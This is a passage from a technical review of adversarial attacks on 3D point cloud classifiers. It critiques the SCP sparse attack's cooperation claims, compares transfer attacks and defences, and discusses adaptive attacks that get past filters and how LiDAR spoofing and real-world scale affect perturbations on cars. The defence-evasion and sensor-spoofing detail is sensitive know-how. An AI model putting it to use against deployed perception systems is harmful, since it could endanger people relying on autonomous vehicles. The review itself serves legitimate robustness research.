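| Pooling | Accuracy on clean objects | Success of OPA |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% |

A median hardly changes when one value becomes extreme, but the network that uses median pooling has the lowest accuracy. Average pooling more than halves the attack's success rate and lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

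A one-point attack is much more constrained on images, because a pixel's brightness must stay within a fixed range. Tan and Kotthaus tried OPA on a network for handwritten digits and succeeded on 1.2% of images. When they let the pixel take values outside that range, the success rate rose to 51.7%. Much of the apparent fragility of point cloud networks to sparse attacks may therefore come from the attacker's freedom to place a point anywhere.

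The second attack, CTA, starts with the highest-ranked point and adds the next ones in order until it succeeds. It fooled PointNet on every object with an average of two points in the main comparison, though another table in the same paper lists six. With a distance penalty, it succeeded on 99.6% of objects with six points and an HD of 0.668. Extra points matter more in targeted attacks. When the target was the class with the lowest score, OPA succeeded on 6.3% of objects, while CTA succeeded on 99.0% using 13 points on average.

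### What it means for points to cooperate

Points cooperate if moving them together lowers the attack loss by more than the sum of what each achieves alone:

$$L\Big(P+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) - L(P) \;<\; \sum_i \big[L(P+\delta_i) - L(P)\big].$$

In $P+\delta_i$, only point $i$ moves. Whether the inequality holds depends on how the points move as well as which points are chosen, so the same two points can work together when they move outwards and weaken each other's effect when they move inwards.

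Max pooling can produce strong cooperation between points. Suppose two points give a feature the values 5 and 4.9, and the attacker wants to lower the maximum. Lowering the first value by 0.5 reduces the maximum by only 0.1, because the second point then sets the maximum. Lowering the second value alone has no effect. Lowering both by 0.5 reduces the maximum by 0.5, five times the sum of the separate effects. If the attacker instead wants to raise the maximum, the points are substitutes, and raising both values to 6 has the same effect as raising either one.

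The choice of loss can also make points appear to cooperate. Suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9, so its raw score is about 2.2 higher than the other class's. Moving either of two points reduces this gap by 1, and moving both reduces it by 2, so their effects on the gap only add up. With the negative cross-entropy as the attack loss, each move alone lowers the loss by 0.159, for a sum of 0.317. Both moves together lower it by 0.494, which looks like cooperation. A test for interactions inside the network should therefore use the raw scores, or at least report results for both the raw scores and the loss.

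### How SCP selects its points

In *Less Is More*, Tang and colleagues try to exploit cooperation between points with an attack called sparse and cooperative perturbation (SCP). They argue that earlier sparse attacks treat points as acting independently. This is only partly true, since Zheng and colleagues recompute their scores after each deletion and Kim and colleagues optimise all the displacements together, but neither method explicitly measures the interaction between two points.

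SCP first keeps the 256 points with the longest gradients. It then uses the Hessian of the attack loss to build a subset of these candidates one point at a time. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient at one point changes when that point or another moves.

Suppose the subset already contains ten points. Their Hessian block $A$ has 30 rows and columns, three for each point. A candidate has its own 3×3 block $C$, and a 30×3 block $B$ describes its interaction with the ten points. Together they form

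$$H' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & C \end{bmatrix}.$$

SCP accepts the candidate if $H'$ is positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction in which the 11 points can move. It doesn't need to recheck the whole matrix. If $A$ is positive definite, $H'$ is too exactly when all eigenvalues of the Schur complement

$$S = C - B^\top A^{-1} B$$

are positive.

To see why, let the candidate move by $v$ and the ten chosen points by $u$. The curvature contributes $u^\top A u + 2u^\top B v + v^\top C v$ to the loss, apart from a factor of one half. For a given $v$, this is smallest when $u = -A^{-1}Bv$, where it equals $v^\top S v$. The Schur complement $S$ is thus the curvature remaining in the candidate's directions after the other points' movement has offset as much of it as possible. In one dimension, with $A = 2$ and $C = 1$, an interaction of $B = 1$ gives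 $S = 0.5$, so the candidate passes, while $B = 1.5$ gives $S = -0.125$, so it fails.

SCP accepts a candidate if the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is above $-10^{-6}$. Tang and colleagues introduce this tolerance to allow for rounding errors and for marginal candidates that may still help. They do not explain how the subset starts or in what order SCP considers candidates, although a greedy procedure can give different subsets for different orders.

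Finally, SCP uses the method of Xiang and colleagues to optimise the displacements of the selected points together. Each gradient step depends on the current positions of all these points, so this stage can exploit interactions between them regardless of how the attack selected them.

### Why convexity is not cooperation

Tang and colleagues define cooperation with a different inequality. For positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1, they call perturbations cooperative if

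$$L\Big(P+\sum_i \alpha_i\delta_i\Big) \;>\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, L(P+\delta_i).$$

They claim that this follows if the loss is strictly convex, which the Hessian test is meant to establish locally. But Jensen's inequality for a strictly convex function gives the opposite sign. The printed sign also contradicts the purpose of the attack, because SCP minimises $L$ and a higher loss for the combined perturbation would mean a weaker attack.

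Reversing the sign solves both problems, provided that a lower loss means a stronger attack. The corrected inequality is still much weaker than the claim that the points cooperate. With two points and equal weights, it compares moving both points half the distance with the average result of moving each one alone the full distance. Cooperation means that moving both points the full distance has a greater effect than the sum of the effects of moving each one alone.

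A simple loss shows the difference. Let $x$ and $y$ be the movements of two points, each along one fixed direction, and let

$$L = -x - y + \tfrac12(x^2+y^2) + bxy.$$

The Hessian has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of $b$. Each move of length 1 gives a loss of −0.5 on its own, so the separate effects add up to −1.

| $b$ | Both points move 0.5 | Both points move 1 | Schur complement | SCP's test |
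|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.5 | 0.75 | passes |
| 0 | −0.75 | −1 | 1 | passes |
| −0.5 | −0.875 | −1.5 | 0.75 | passes |
| −1.5 | −1.125 | −2.5 | −1.25 | fails |

In all four rows, two half moves give a lower loss than the average of −0.5, as the corrected inequality requires. The second point adds nothing to the effect of the first when $b = 0.5$, and the two effects add up when $b = 0$. The points cooperate only in the last two rows, and the test rejects the row where they cooperate most strongly.

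To second order, the joint effect of two points differs from the sum of their separate effects by $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian that links them. The points cooperate if this number is negative. The Schur complement can't show its sign, because reversing the sign of $B$ leaves $B^\top A^{-1}B$ unchanged. That term is positive semidefinite, so interaction can lower the eigenvalues of $S$ but never raise them. For a given $C$, the candidates that pass most easily are therefore those that do not interact with the chosen points.

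The recommended loss, negative cross-entropy, causes a further problem because it never curves upwards as a function of the raw scores. In a network with only linear layers, max pooling and units that set negative values to zero, the scores depend linearly on the coordinates until some unit or maximum switches. Between switches, the attack loss therefore has no upward curvature in any direction, so no point could pass a strict test, although a few with curvature close to zero could pass within the tolerance. The standard PointNet can have upward curvature because its alignment networks multiply the coordinates by a matrix that itself depends on them. Attention weights can have a similar effect in Point Transformer.

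The test also misses that the two points in the max pooling example work together. While their values are 5 and 4.9, the second point has neither a gradient nor a second derivative through this feature. If it isn't the maximum for any other feature, the gradient screening would rank it last.

In tests on PointNet, Tang and colleagues also counted, for each perturbed point, how many others satisfied their inequality as printed and how many satisfied the reverse. Partners of the first kind were more common, and a few points had over a hundred of them. They interpret this as evidence of cooperation. But if the loss were strictly convex over the range of the moves, every pair would satisfy the reverse inequality. The result fits a loss that curves downwards, which the negative cross-entropy tends to produce even when contributions to the scores only add up. It could also mean the experiment used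 a different sign from the printed formula.

SCP's subsets may still be effective. They consist of points with large gradients, and an optimiser can converge to a minimum more reliably when the loss curves upwards. Either the large gradients or the upward curvature could explain a strong attack, even if the points do not cooperate.

### Results against other sparse attacks

SCP succeeded against four networks on every object in ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. The table below shows the ModelNet40 results. Tang and colleagues also compared the greedy selection with a version that computes the full Hessian.

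| Network | Kim and colleagues, success | Kim and colleagues, points | SCP, points | SCP, seconds | Complete Hessian, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.38% | 36 | 34 | 11.66 | 87.89 |
| DGCNN | 73.64% | 138 | 62 | 24.27 | 197.96 |
| Point Transformer | 54.69% | 207 | 52 | 43.47 | 349.15 |
| Mamba3D | 73.32% | 74 | 49 | 37.09 | 285.25 |

The greedy version is about eight times faster, selects almost the same number of points and causes similar distortion. These results are good evidence for the shortcut, but they do not test the selection criterion, because both versions look for subsets with a positive definite Hessian.

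On PointNet, SCP moves only two fewer points than the older attack. The difference is much larger on the other networks, where features depend on neighbourhoods and points have more ways to interact. This fits the idea behind SCP, but differences in tuning are a simpler explanation. Tang and colleagues ran the older sparse attacks with the settings from the original papers but tuned SCP for its highest success rate. Kim and colleagues had chosen their two weights by exhaustive search in experiments based mainly on PointNet. SCP also searches for a suitable weight for each object.

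The comparison leaves out some strong competitors, including OPA and CTA, which reached 98.7% and 100% on PointNet by moving one or two points, though much farther. It also leaves out SPGA, which Tang and colleagues discuss among earlier sparse attacks.

### How far the selected points move

Limiting the subset's size shows what SCP gains from additional points. The next table gives the published $l_2$ norms and success rates for PointNet on ModelNet40. The typical displacement is the norm divided by the square root of the number of moved points, which is assumed to be 34 in the last row.

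| Points moved | Success | $l_2$ norm | Typical displacement | HD (10⁻²) | Square root of HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.449 | 0.32 | 6.06 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.20 | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.443 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.476 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| About 30 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

A success rate of 87.8% with two points is remarkable, but each point typically moves by about a third of the object's radius, if the cloud fits the unit sphere. This is much less than in OPA but still not small. With about 30 points, the points move less than a third as far.

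The table also allows a rough check on whether the points work together. If all the points had equal gradients and their effects simply added up, 34 points would need an $l_2$ norm of roughly 0.11, about a quarter of what two points need. Cooperation would lower it further. The norm instead rises from 0.449 for two points to 0.521 for 34. This does not rule out cooperation, because later points have smaller gradients, the averages probably include more of the hard objects, and the attack may minimise a different measure of distortion. But the published figures give no evidence that adding points makes the whole perturbation more efficient.

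The published HD of 0.00315 is almost certainly squared, because an unsquared value would be hard to reconcile with these displacements. Every new point would have to lie within about 0.003 of an old one, and every old position within about 0.003 of a new one. But the selected points typically move by 0.09, and in a cloud of this density, a point that moves away usually leaves a gap of about 0.03. If the value is squared, the distance is about 0.056, which fits the displacements well.

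This changes the comparison on PointNet, where Tang and colleagues give the same figures for the attack of Kim and colleagues as the original paper, whose formula does not square the distances. Without squaring, SCP's HD is about 0.056, three times the 0.0188 listed for Kim and colleagues. The published table gives SCP's HD as 0.0032, which makes it look much lower. Kim and colleagues scaled their objects to a unit cube, which could shrink their distances by up to half compared with a unit sphere, but even doubled, their HD would be only 0.038. The Chamfer distances have the same problem.

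The comparison with dense attacks does not depend on the convention, as long as Tang and colleagues used the same formulas throughout. On PointNet, SI-Adv moved 998 points with an $l_2$ norm of 0.779, or about 0.025 per point. SCP moved 34 points with a norm of 0.521, or about 0.089 per point, more than three times as much. SCP still has the lower CD, 0.000074 compared with 0.000286, partly because the CD averages over the whole cloud and the 990 unmoved points contribute nothing. Per moved point, SCP adds about eight times as much to the CD as SI-Adv does.

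The HD does not have this weakness, and SCP also has the lower HD on PointNet, at 0.00315 compared with 0.02259 for SI-Adv. SI-Adv evidently moves a few points very far, while SCP spreads its movement more evenly over its small subset of points.

SCP does not always have this advantage. On ScanObjectNN, the frequency-domain attack AOF has a lower HD than SCP on all four networks. On ModelNet40 with DGCNN, SCP's $l_2$ norm is slightly higher than SI-Adv's. Tang and colleagues say that SCP changes two orders of magnitude fewer points than dense attacks, but it changes 34 to 62 of the 1,024 points, which is about 17 to 30 times fewer.

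### The missing comparison

The most important experiment would replace SCP's selection with a simpler one and keep everything else the same. If SCP selects 34 points for an object, the simplest alternative is to take the 34 with the largest gradients and optimise their displacements in the same way. A second is to draw 34 at random from the 256 candidates. Tang and colleagues report neither comparison, so SCP's success could come entirely from the gradient screening and the joint optimisation.

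Results from other attacks support this possibility. On PointNet, Kim and colleagues reached similar success rates from very different starting sets, and Tan and Kotthaus found that the plain gradient picks a suitable single point for 82.5% of objects. Choosing the right points could matter much less when an attack moves 34 of them than when it moves one, because a few bad choices would still leave plenty of useful points.

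A more direct test of cooperation would measure it on the network itself. For two candidates with trial displacements $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = L(P+\delta_i+\delta_j) - L(P+\delta_i) - L(P+\delta_j) + L(P).$$

A negative value means the points cooperate. The 256 candidates form 32,640 pairs, and each pair needs one new evaluation of the network once the separate effects are known. Unlike the Hessian, this measure also captures switches in max pooling if the trial moves are long enough. An experiment could then select subsets with strongly negative interactions and compare them with subsets of the same size that have similar gradients but interactions close to zero. If the cooperative subsets needed shorter moves to fool the network, this would support the central claim of *Less Is More*.

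SubAttack, from *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, chooses between combinations of subsets of points, so it already accounts for any interaction between the subsets. But the subsets have 256 points each, so they are far too large to identify a few points that work together.

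## Whether the attacks carry over to other networks and survive defences

*Less Is More* tests SCP with full access to the attacked network and leaves black-box use to future work. An attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on a substitute network, called a surrogate, and hope that the perturbation also fools the real one. The real network may also have a defence in front of it.

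### Why a perfect white-box attack can fail elsewhere

In 2023, Ji, Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over to other networks under uniform conditions, in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. They computed 11 attacks on one PointNet and gave the altered ModelNet40 objects to eight other networks, including a second PointNet with different training settings. Attacks that move points could change each coordinate by at most 0.16. The attack of Xiang and colleagues, which had succeeded on every object in its original white-box test, lowered the second PointNet's accuracy only from 87.6% to 85.6%. Across the eight networks, the average loss was 1.3 percentage points.

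He, Liu and colleagues, in *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization*, attribute poor transfer to adversarial examples lying too close to the decision boundary. Suppose the true class leads by 2 in the raw scores of two networks, and each 0.1 of movement reduces the lead by 1 in the surrogate but by only 0.6 in the other network. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just after 0.2, when the true class still leads by 0.8 in the other network, although fooling both would take about 0.33.

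An attack tuned to look subtle may transfer worse because it avoids the extra movement that would help. A looser limit on movement does not help if the attack never uses the extra room. When He and colleagues compared attacks with limits of 0.18 and 0.45 per coordinate, the average transfer rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack rose only from 12.2% to 12.6%.

Ji and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between imperceptibility and transferability, because GeoA³ and several other attacks with low distortion transferred poorly. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* argues the opposite, on the grounds that networks generally learn the geometry of shapes, so an attack that preserves the geometry should carry over. This argument is weak as it stands, because a network that cannot distinguish the altered cloud from the original will give both the same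 class, and the attack fails if that class is correct.

SI-Adv slides points along the surface, yet it transferred better than every other attack in the benchmark except PGD. But it had a much larger Hausdorff distance than GeoA³ in two of the three earlier comparisons. The trade-off may therefore have more to do with how far the points move than with how well the surface is preserved.

### Making the perturbation less specific

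To avoid overfitting, several attacks require the perturbation to keep working after the cloud is transformed. AdvPC passes the altered cloud through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud and reconstructs it, and requires both the altered cloud and its reconstruction to fool the surrogate. ITA replaces the fixed autoencoder with a second network that learns which distortion most weakens the attack. The attack then adapts to that distortion, and the two alternate.

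He and colleagues instead split the perturbation at random. They draw a mask $\Gamma$ that contains a 0 or a 1 for every coordinate and write

$$\Delta = \Gamma\odot\Delta + (1-\Gamma)\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each coordinate's displacement thus goes into one of two parts. When they split GeoA³ perturbations that had fooled PointNet, each part still fooled it about 84% of the time at a limit of 0.18. Their PF-Attack optimises the whole perturbation and both parts together, with a new random split at every iteration. If each part works alone, the whole should lie well beyond the boundary.

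The printed loss does not quite express this. For each part, the attack minimises the squared gap between the probabilities of the true class and the strongest wrong class, which is zero at the decision boundary. If a part is already misclassified, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the term is 0.49, and minimising it would pull the part back towards the boundary. The term clearly helps, so the code may use a different form. Transfer rates from PointNet to three other networks were 4% to 13% without the term and 26% to 59% with it.

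He and colleagues tested the attacks on 250 ModelNet40 objects and averaged the results over all pairs of four networks. At a perturbation limit of 0.18, GeoA³ transferred 12.4% of the time, AdvPC 30.8% and PF-Attack 40.2%. Two of the four networks were versions of PointNet++, which makes some of the transfers easier. PF-Attack examples computed on PointNet also fooled Point Transformer on 51.3% of objects, compared with 21.6% for GeoA³.

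### Changing the broad shape

Other attacks use changes that many networks are likely to register. AOF perturbs the low-frequency part of the cloud. Frequency here refers to a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. For displacements along one axis, the quantity

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} (\delta_i-\delta_j)^2$$

is small when neighbours move alike (low frequency) and large when they move in opposite directions (high frequency). Take four points in a row, each linked to the next. If all rise by 0.01, the sum is zero. If they alternately rise and sink by 0.01, it is 0.0012, although the $l_2$ norm is 0.02 in both cases.

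MAT-Adv (Tang et al., *Computer Aided Geometric Design*, March 2026; preprint 2025) perturbs the medial axis transform, which describes a shape by the largest spheres that fit inside it. A round chair leg becomes a row of spheres along its axis, and enlarging one by 0.01 thickens that part of the leg by about as much. One network converts the cloud to 128 spheres with extra features, and another samples eight points on each sphere and refines them into a cloud of 1,024. The attack changes the spheres' centres, radii and features. At each iteration it also switches off the perturbation on a random half of the spheres, so that its effect doesn't depend on a small group of them.

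Tang and colleagues compared the methods on ShapeNet Part with PointNet as the surrogate. The table gives success rates at a limit of 0.18 per coordinate.

| Attack | PointNet (white-box) | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| AdvPC | 100% | 15.0% | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| PF-Attack | 51.3% | 15.1% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| AOF | 100% | 25.2% | 17.0% | 12.8% |
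| MAT-Adv | 81.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

MAT-Adv transfers best here, even though it is weaker than AOF on the surrogate. Replacing all the points with reconstructed ones explains little of this advantage, since reconstructing clean objects lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. PF-Attack may be at a disadvantage because it fooled its surrogate only half the time, compared with every time on ModelNet40 in its own paper.

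On the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, PF-Attack reached 100% success on every surrogate and beat MAT-Adv in four of the 12 transfers at the same limit. Success also depends heavily on the target network. MAT-Adv perturbations computed on DGCNN fooled Mamba3D on 60.1% of ShapeNet Part objects but Point Transformer on only 16.4%.

Raising the perturbation limit to 0.45 increased MAT-Adv's transfer rates to between 41% and 54% for attacks generated on PointNet. But 0.45 is nearly a quarter of the range from −1 to 1, so the perturbation need not be subtle.

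*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable* also changes the object's broad shape. It surrounds the object with a coarse mesh, called a cage, and deforms the cage to move the points inside. Like the medial spheres, the cage makes neighbouring points move together.

### What each defence assumes

The usual outlier filter, statistical outlier removal, assumes that attacked points are isolated. With $d_i$ as a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours, often just two, it deletes the point if

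$$d_i > \mu + 1.1\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the cloud. If the distances followed a bell curve, the filter would delete about 14% of the points even from a clean object. The threshold is also relative. If an attack roughens the whole cloud, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ grow too, and the filter can miss the change.

DUP-Net applies this filter and then adds points to the remaining cloud with an upsampling network, relying on the upsampler to restore the natural surface. IF-Defense goes further and reconstructs the surface with a network trained on clean shapes, which relies on the attack having left enough of the shape to recognise. Adversarial training does not change the input, but it relies on future attacks resembling those in the training data.

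Ji and colleagues propose hybrid training, which combines added points, deleted points and PGD. They also test it together with the outlier filter and the surface reconstruction from IF-Defense. The table averages their published accuracies over PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv. It leaves out the other four networks because their results under hybrid training nearly match those under IF-Defense, and some are identical to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error.

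| Attack | No defence | Outlier filter | IF-Defense | Hybrid training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, moved points | 88% | 87% | 86% | 89% | 87% |
| AdvPC | 76% | 83% | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| GeoA³ | 73% | 76% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Deletion of 200 points | 70% | 66% | 71% | 84% | 83% |
| AOF | 57% | 68% | 77% | 76% | 83% |
| SI-Adv | 31% | 68% | 74% | 54% | 79% |
| PGD | 20% | 24% | 38% | 80% | 73% |

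The combined defence lowered accuracy on clean objects only slightly, from 89% to 88%. The outlier filter hardly affects PGD, possibly because PGD moves so many points that few stand out. The filter also makes the deletion attack slightly more damaging, since it removes still more of the object. Hybrid training works best against the attacks in its training data and much less well against SI-Adv. The SI-Adv result is uncertain, because the paper's main results give PointNet with hybrid training an accuracy of 53% under this attack, while another table gives 76%.

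The filter weakens SI-Adv here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' white-box test. A transferred perturbation probably fools the network by a smaller margin, so it is more likely to fail when the filter deletes some of its points.

Attacks on the broad shape survive the input defences better. Tang and colleagues tested this on PointNet with the ShapeNet Part dataset and a limit of 0.45. All three attacks below fooled the undefended network every time.

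| Attack | Outlier filter | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 58.8% |
| AOF | 39.4% | 32.5% | 7.1% | 64.6% |
| MAT-Adv | 71.6% | 63.7% | 42.0% | 29.1% |

AdvPC is optimised against an autoencoder's reconstructions, but it almost never survives those of IF-Defense. MAT-Adv does much better against IF-Defense, although adversarial training stops it more effectively than the other two.

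An outside attacker has to fool an unknown network and get past its defence at the same time. Tang and colleagues generated MAT-Adv attacks on PointNet and tested them on PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv, each protected by IF-Defense. The attacks succeeded on only 11% to 13% of objects, even at the limit of 0.45, compared with about 1% for AdvPC.

### Filtering the high frequencies

*PWAVEP* assumes that subtle perturbations are mostly high-frequency. It argues theoretically that, for a given $l_2$ norm, moving neighbours in opposite directions gives a lower earth mover's distance (EMD) than moving them together. An experiment with perturbations of norm 2 in ten frequency bands confirmed this. The EMD fell as the frequency rose, while the Chamfer distance (CD) stayed nearly constant.

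This supports the claim for attackers who want a low EMD. According to the same experiment, an attack that penalises only the CD gains nothing from high frequencies. The perturbations were also large, with a typical displacement of 0.06 per point if the clouds had 1,024 points.

Because wavelets are local and each covers one frequency band, the defence can filter one part of an object without smoothing all of it. It ranks points by a score that combines how strongly the high-frequency wavelets at a point affect the network's loss with how unusual the point's distance to its neighbours is. The true class is unknown, so the loss is calculated using the network's own prediction. The defence deletes the top 1% of points and removes the most suspicious wavelet band from the next 9%. It needs no training, but it needs the network's gradients. With estimated gradients, accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage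 points on average and by up to 19 for PointNet++.

The table shows PointNet's accuracy on attacked ModelNet40 objects. PointCVAR deletes points that strongly influence the network's decision, and Ada3Diff removes noise with a diffusion model. The low-pass filter discards all high frequencies.

| Defence | GeoA³ | SI-Adv | HiT-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Outlier filter | 62.3% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
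| PointCVAR | 75.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Ada3Diff | 64.3% | 51.1% | 63.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 70.6% | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| PWAVEP | 80.2% | 75.5% | 66.5% |

PWAVEP gives the best result in all three columns and lowers accuracy on clean objects by about one percentage point. On DGCNN, however, both the low-pass filter and Ada3Diff did better against GeoA³.

HiT-ADV, which deforms the object smoothly, is the hardest of the three for PWAVEP to undo. The low-pass filter beats the outlier filter by about eight percentage points against GeoA³ but by less than one against HiT-ADV, as expected if HiT-ADV uses lower frequencies. The comparison does not include AOF and MAT-Adv, which would be a stronger test of the assumption.

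### Attackers who know the defence

In all these tests of filters and reconstructions, the attacker apparently ignores the defence. Sun and colleagues showed in 2020 how much this affects the results. The filter in DUP-Net has no useful gradient, because it either keeps a point or deletes it. Their attack treats the set of kept points as fixed, computes the gradient for those points through the upsampler and the classifier, and updates the set at the next step. The table shows the accuracy on ModelNet40 objects under attacks computed with and without parts of the defence.

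| Attack computed on | PointNet alone | With upsampler | Full DUP-Net | Mean $l_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The first row reproduces the kind of test in which DUP-Net had looked strong. The adaptive attack defeats DUP-Net completely but needs a perturbation about twice as large. Even an ordinary PGD attack limited to 0.01 per coordinate reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%, so the defence had worked mainly against attacks that move a few points far.

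They also broke GvG-PointNet++, a network designed to detect damaged regions. The network predicts the object's centre from each local region and discards the features of regions whose prediction is too far off. With a limit of 0.05, an ordinary attack reduced accuracy to 5.4%. An attack aimed only at the centre predictions reduced it to zero, by making the network discard good features until too few were left to classify the object.

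Adversarial training held up better, but Sun and colleagues found that the pooling layer limits its effectiveness. With max pooling, each feature learns from only one of the 1,024 points. Their replacement, DeepSym, sorts each feature's values over all the points and feeds the sorted list to a small network, which can learn to use the whole distribution. They trained PointNet on seven-step PGD attacks and tested it on 200-step attacks, both with a perturbation limit of 0.05.

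| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Median pooling is the weakest choice here, where many points move slightly, although it almost completely stopped the one-point attack of Tan and Kotthaus. DeepSym's highest published accuracy under attack is 47.0%, so more than half of the attacked objects were still misclassified in 2020. That result came from training with 20 attack steps and without random rotations of the objects. Max pooling reached 18.5% in the same setting. Neither the 2023 benchmark nor the tests of MAT-Adv and PWAVEP include DeepSym.

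The same experiments show that testing with a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The adversarially trained PointNet with max pooling kept an accuracy of 72.8% against a single gradient step, but only 24.3% against an iterative version of the attack.

*RDPA*, a sparse attack that Shi, Chen and colleagues presented at IJCAI in 2025, builds the defence into its training. It moves 36 points, chosen from a few small regions with pronounced local structure. A trained network produces all the displacements in one pass, taking 0.03 seconds per object. The network's loss penalises points whose average distance to their neighbours exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation, computed for two, four and eight neighbours. The outlier filter uses nearly the same statistic.

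On PointNet and ModelNet40, RDPA succeeded on 93.5% of objects without a defence and on 81.4% with the outlier filter. The filter reduced the success rate of Kim and colleagues' sparse attack from 89.4% to 13.8%. When Shi and colleagues removed the penalty, RDPA's success rate against the filter fell to 57.4%, so the penalty matters a great deal, but the rest of the design also helps. RDPA evades the filter better than Kim and colleagues' attack but distorts the objects more, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.095, nearly five times as large.

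RDPA transferred to four other networks 15.6% to 27.1% of the time. These rates rose to between 46% and 55% when a defence deleted 500 random points. Much of this increase probably comes from the deletion itself, because another sparse attack, which transferred less than 3% of the time without the deletion, reached 12% to 29% with it. Testing the networks on clean objects with 500 random points removed would show how many errors the deletion causes on its own.

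Shi and colleagues tested RDPA only against random deletion and the outlier filter, so we don't know whether it survives surface reconstruction or adversarial training. *PWAVEP* reports no attack that takes its wavelet filter into account. Most of the filter's operations are differentiable, and an attack could hold its choice of points fixed at each step, as the attack on DUP-Net did. Until someone tests such an attack, the high accuracies reported for the filter apply only to attackers who do not know about it.

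## From point files to real sensors and robots

An attacker can alter a point cloud by editing the stored file, changing the object itself, or interfering with the signal that reaches the sensor. Nearly all the attacks described so far edit the file, so the network reads exactly the coordinates the attacker chose. If the attacker changes the object, for example by attaching a printed part, the sensor measures the changed surface correctly. In a signal attack, called spoofing, the object stays the same but the sensor records false distances. According to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), spoofing is hard to recognise because it requires no contact with the sensor and does not interfere with the processing or transmission of its data.

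### What a scan does to a perturbation

According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a LiDAR fires pulses at many predetermined angles. It normally records one distance per ray, although some models can keep a second return. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) gives the horizontal angle between neighbouring rays as 0.1358 degrees in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives. At 20 m, neighbouring rays are therefore 4.7 cm apart, and the back of a car 1.8 m wide gets about 38 points in each row.

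A single scan of a car records no points on its far side. Most attack experiments use clouds that cover the whole object, so an attack can rely on points that would never appear together in a single scan. On a convex object, each patch of the surface is visible from about half of all directions. If SCP, the sparse attack of Tang and colleagues, moves 34 points spread over such an object, a scan from a random direction would on average cover only 17 of their locations.

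The sampling also changes from scan to scan. If the car rolls forward by 2 cm, the same rays hit slightly different places. SI-Adv and some other attacks slide stored points along the surface, but a new scan largely undoes this movement because the surface itself hasn't changed. Nothing of the slide remains on a flat panel. On a curved surface, a tangent step leaves a small bulge, which is the only part of the change that could survive printing.

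Spoofing has the opposite limitation. With the sensor at the origin, a point lies at $p = r\,u$, where $u$ is the unit vector along the ray and $r$ the measured distance. A false distance $r+\rho$ displaces the point by

$$\delta = \rho\,u,$$

so the ray fixes the direction and the attacker can change only the length. If $\theta$ is the angle between the ray and the surface normal, the normal part of the displacement has length $|\rho|\cos\theta$ and the tangent part $|\rho|\sin\theta$. For a false distance that is off by 10 cm:

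| Angle between ray and normal | Movement off the surface | Movement along the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 cm | 0 cm |
| 30° | 8.7 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 60° | 5.0 cm | 8.7 cm |
| 80° | 1.7 cm | 9.8 cm |

A false distance moves a point entirely along the surface normal if the surface faces the sensor, but mostly along the surface itself if the sensor sees it at a grazing angle, as with a car roof. ITA, which moves each point along its normal, comes closest to what spoofing can do, but only on the parts that face the sensor.

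Occlusion restricts the direction further. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a false return behind the real surface has no effect, while one in front of it hides the real point. Under these rules, adding a return can move a point towards the sensor but not into the object.

### From unit spheres to centimetres

A car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high fits in a sphere with a radius of about 2.5 m. A cup 10 cm high and 8 cm wide fits in one of about 6 cm. Displacements on a model scaled to radius 1 then convert as follows:

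| Displacement | Where it occurs | On the car | On the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Roughly the average in Xiang and colleagues' attack | 2.5 cm | 0.6 mm |
| 0.05 | A common limit per coordinate | 12.5 cm | 3 mm |
| 0.09 | Typical for SCP with 34 points | 22.5 cm | 5.4 mm |
| 0.18 | A limit per coordinate in transfer tests | 45 cm | 11 mm |
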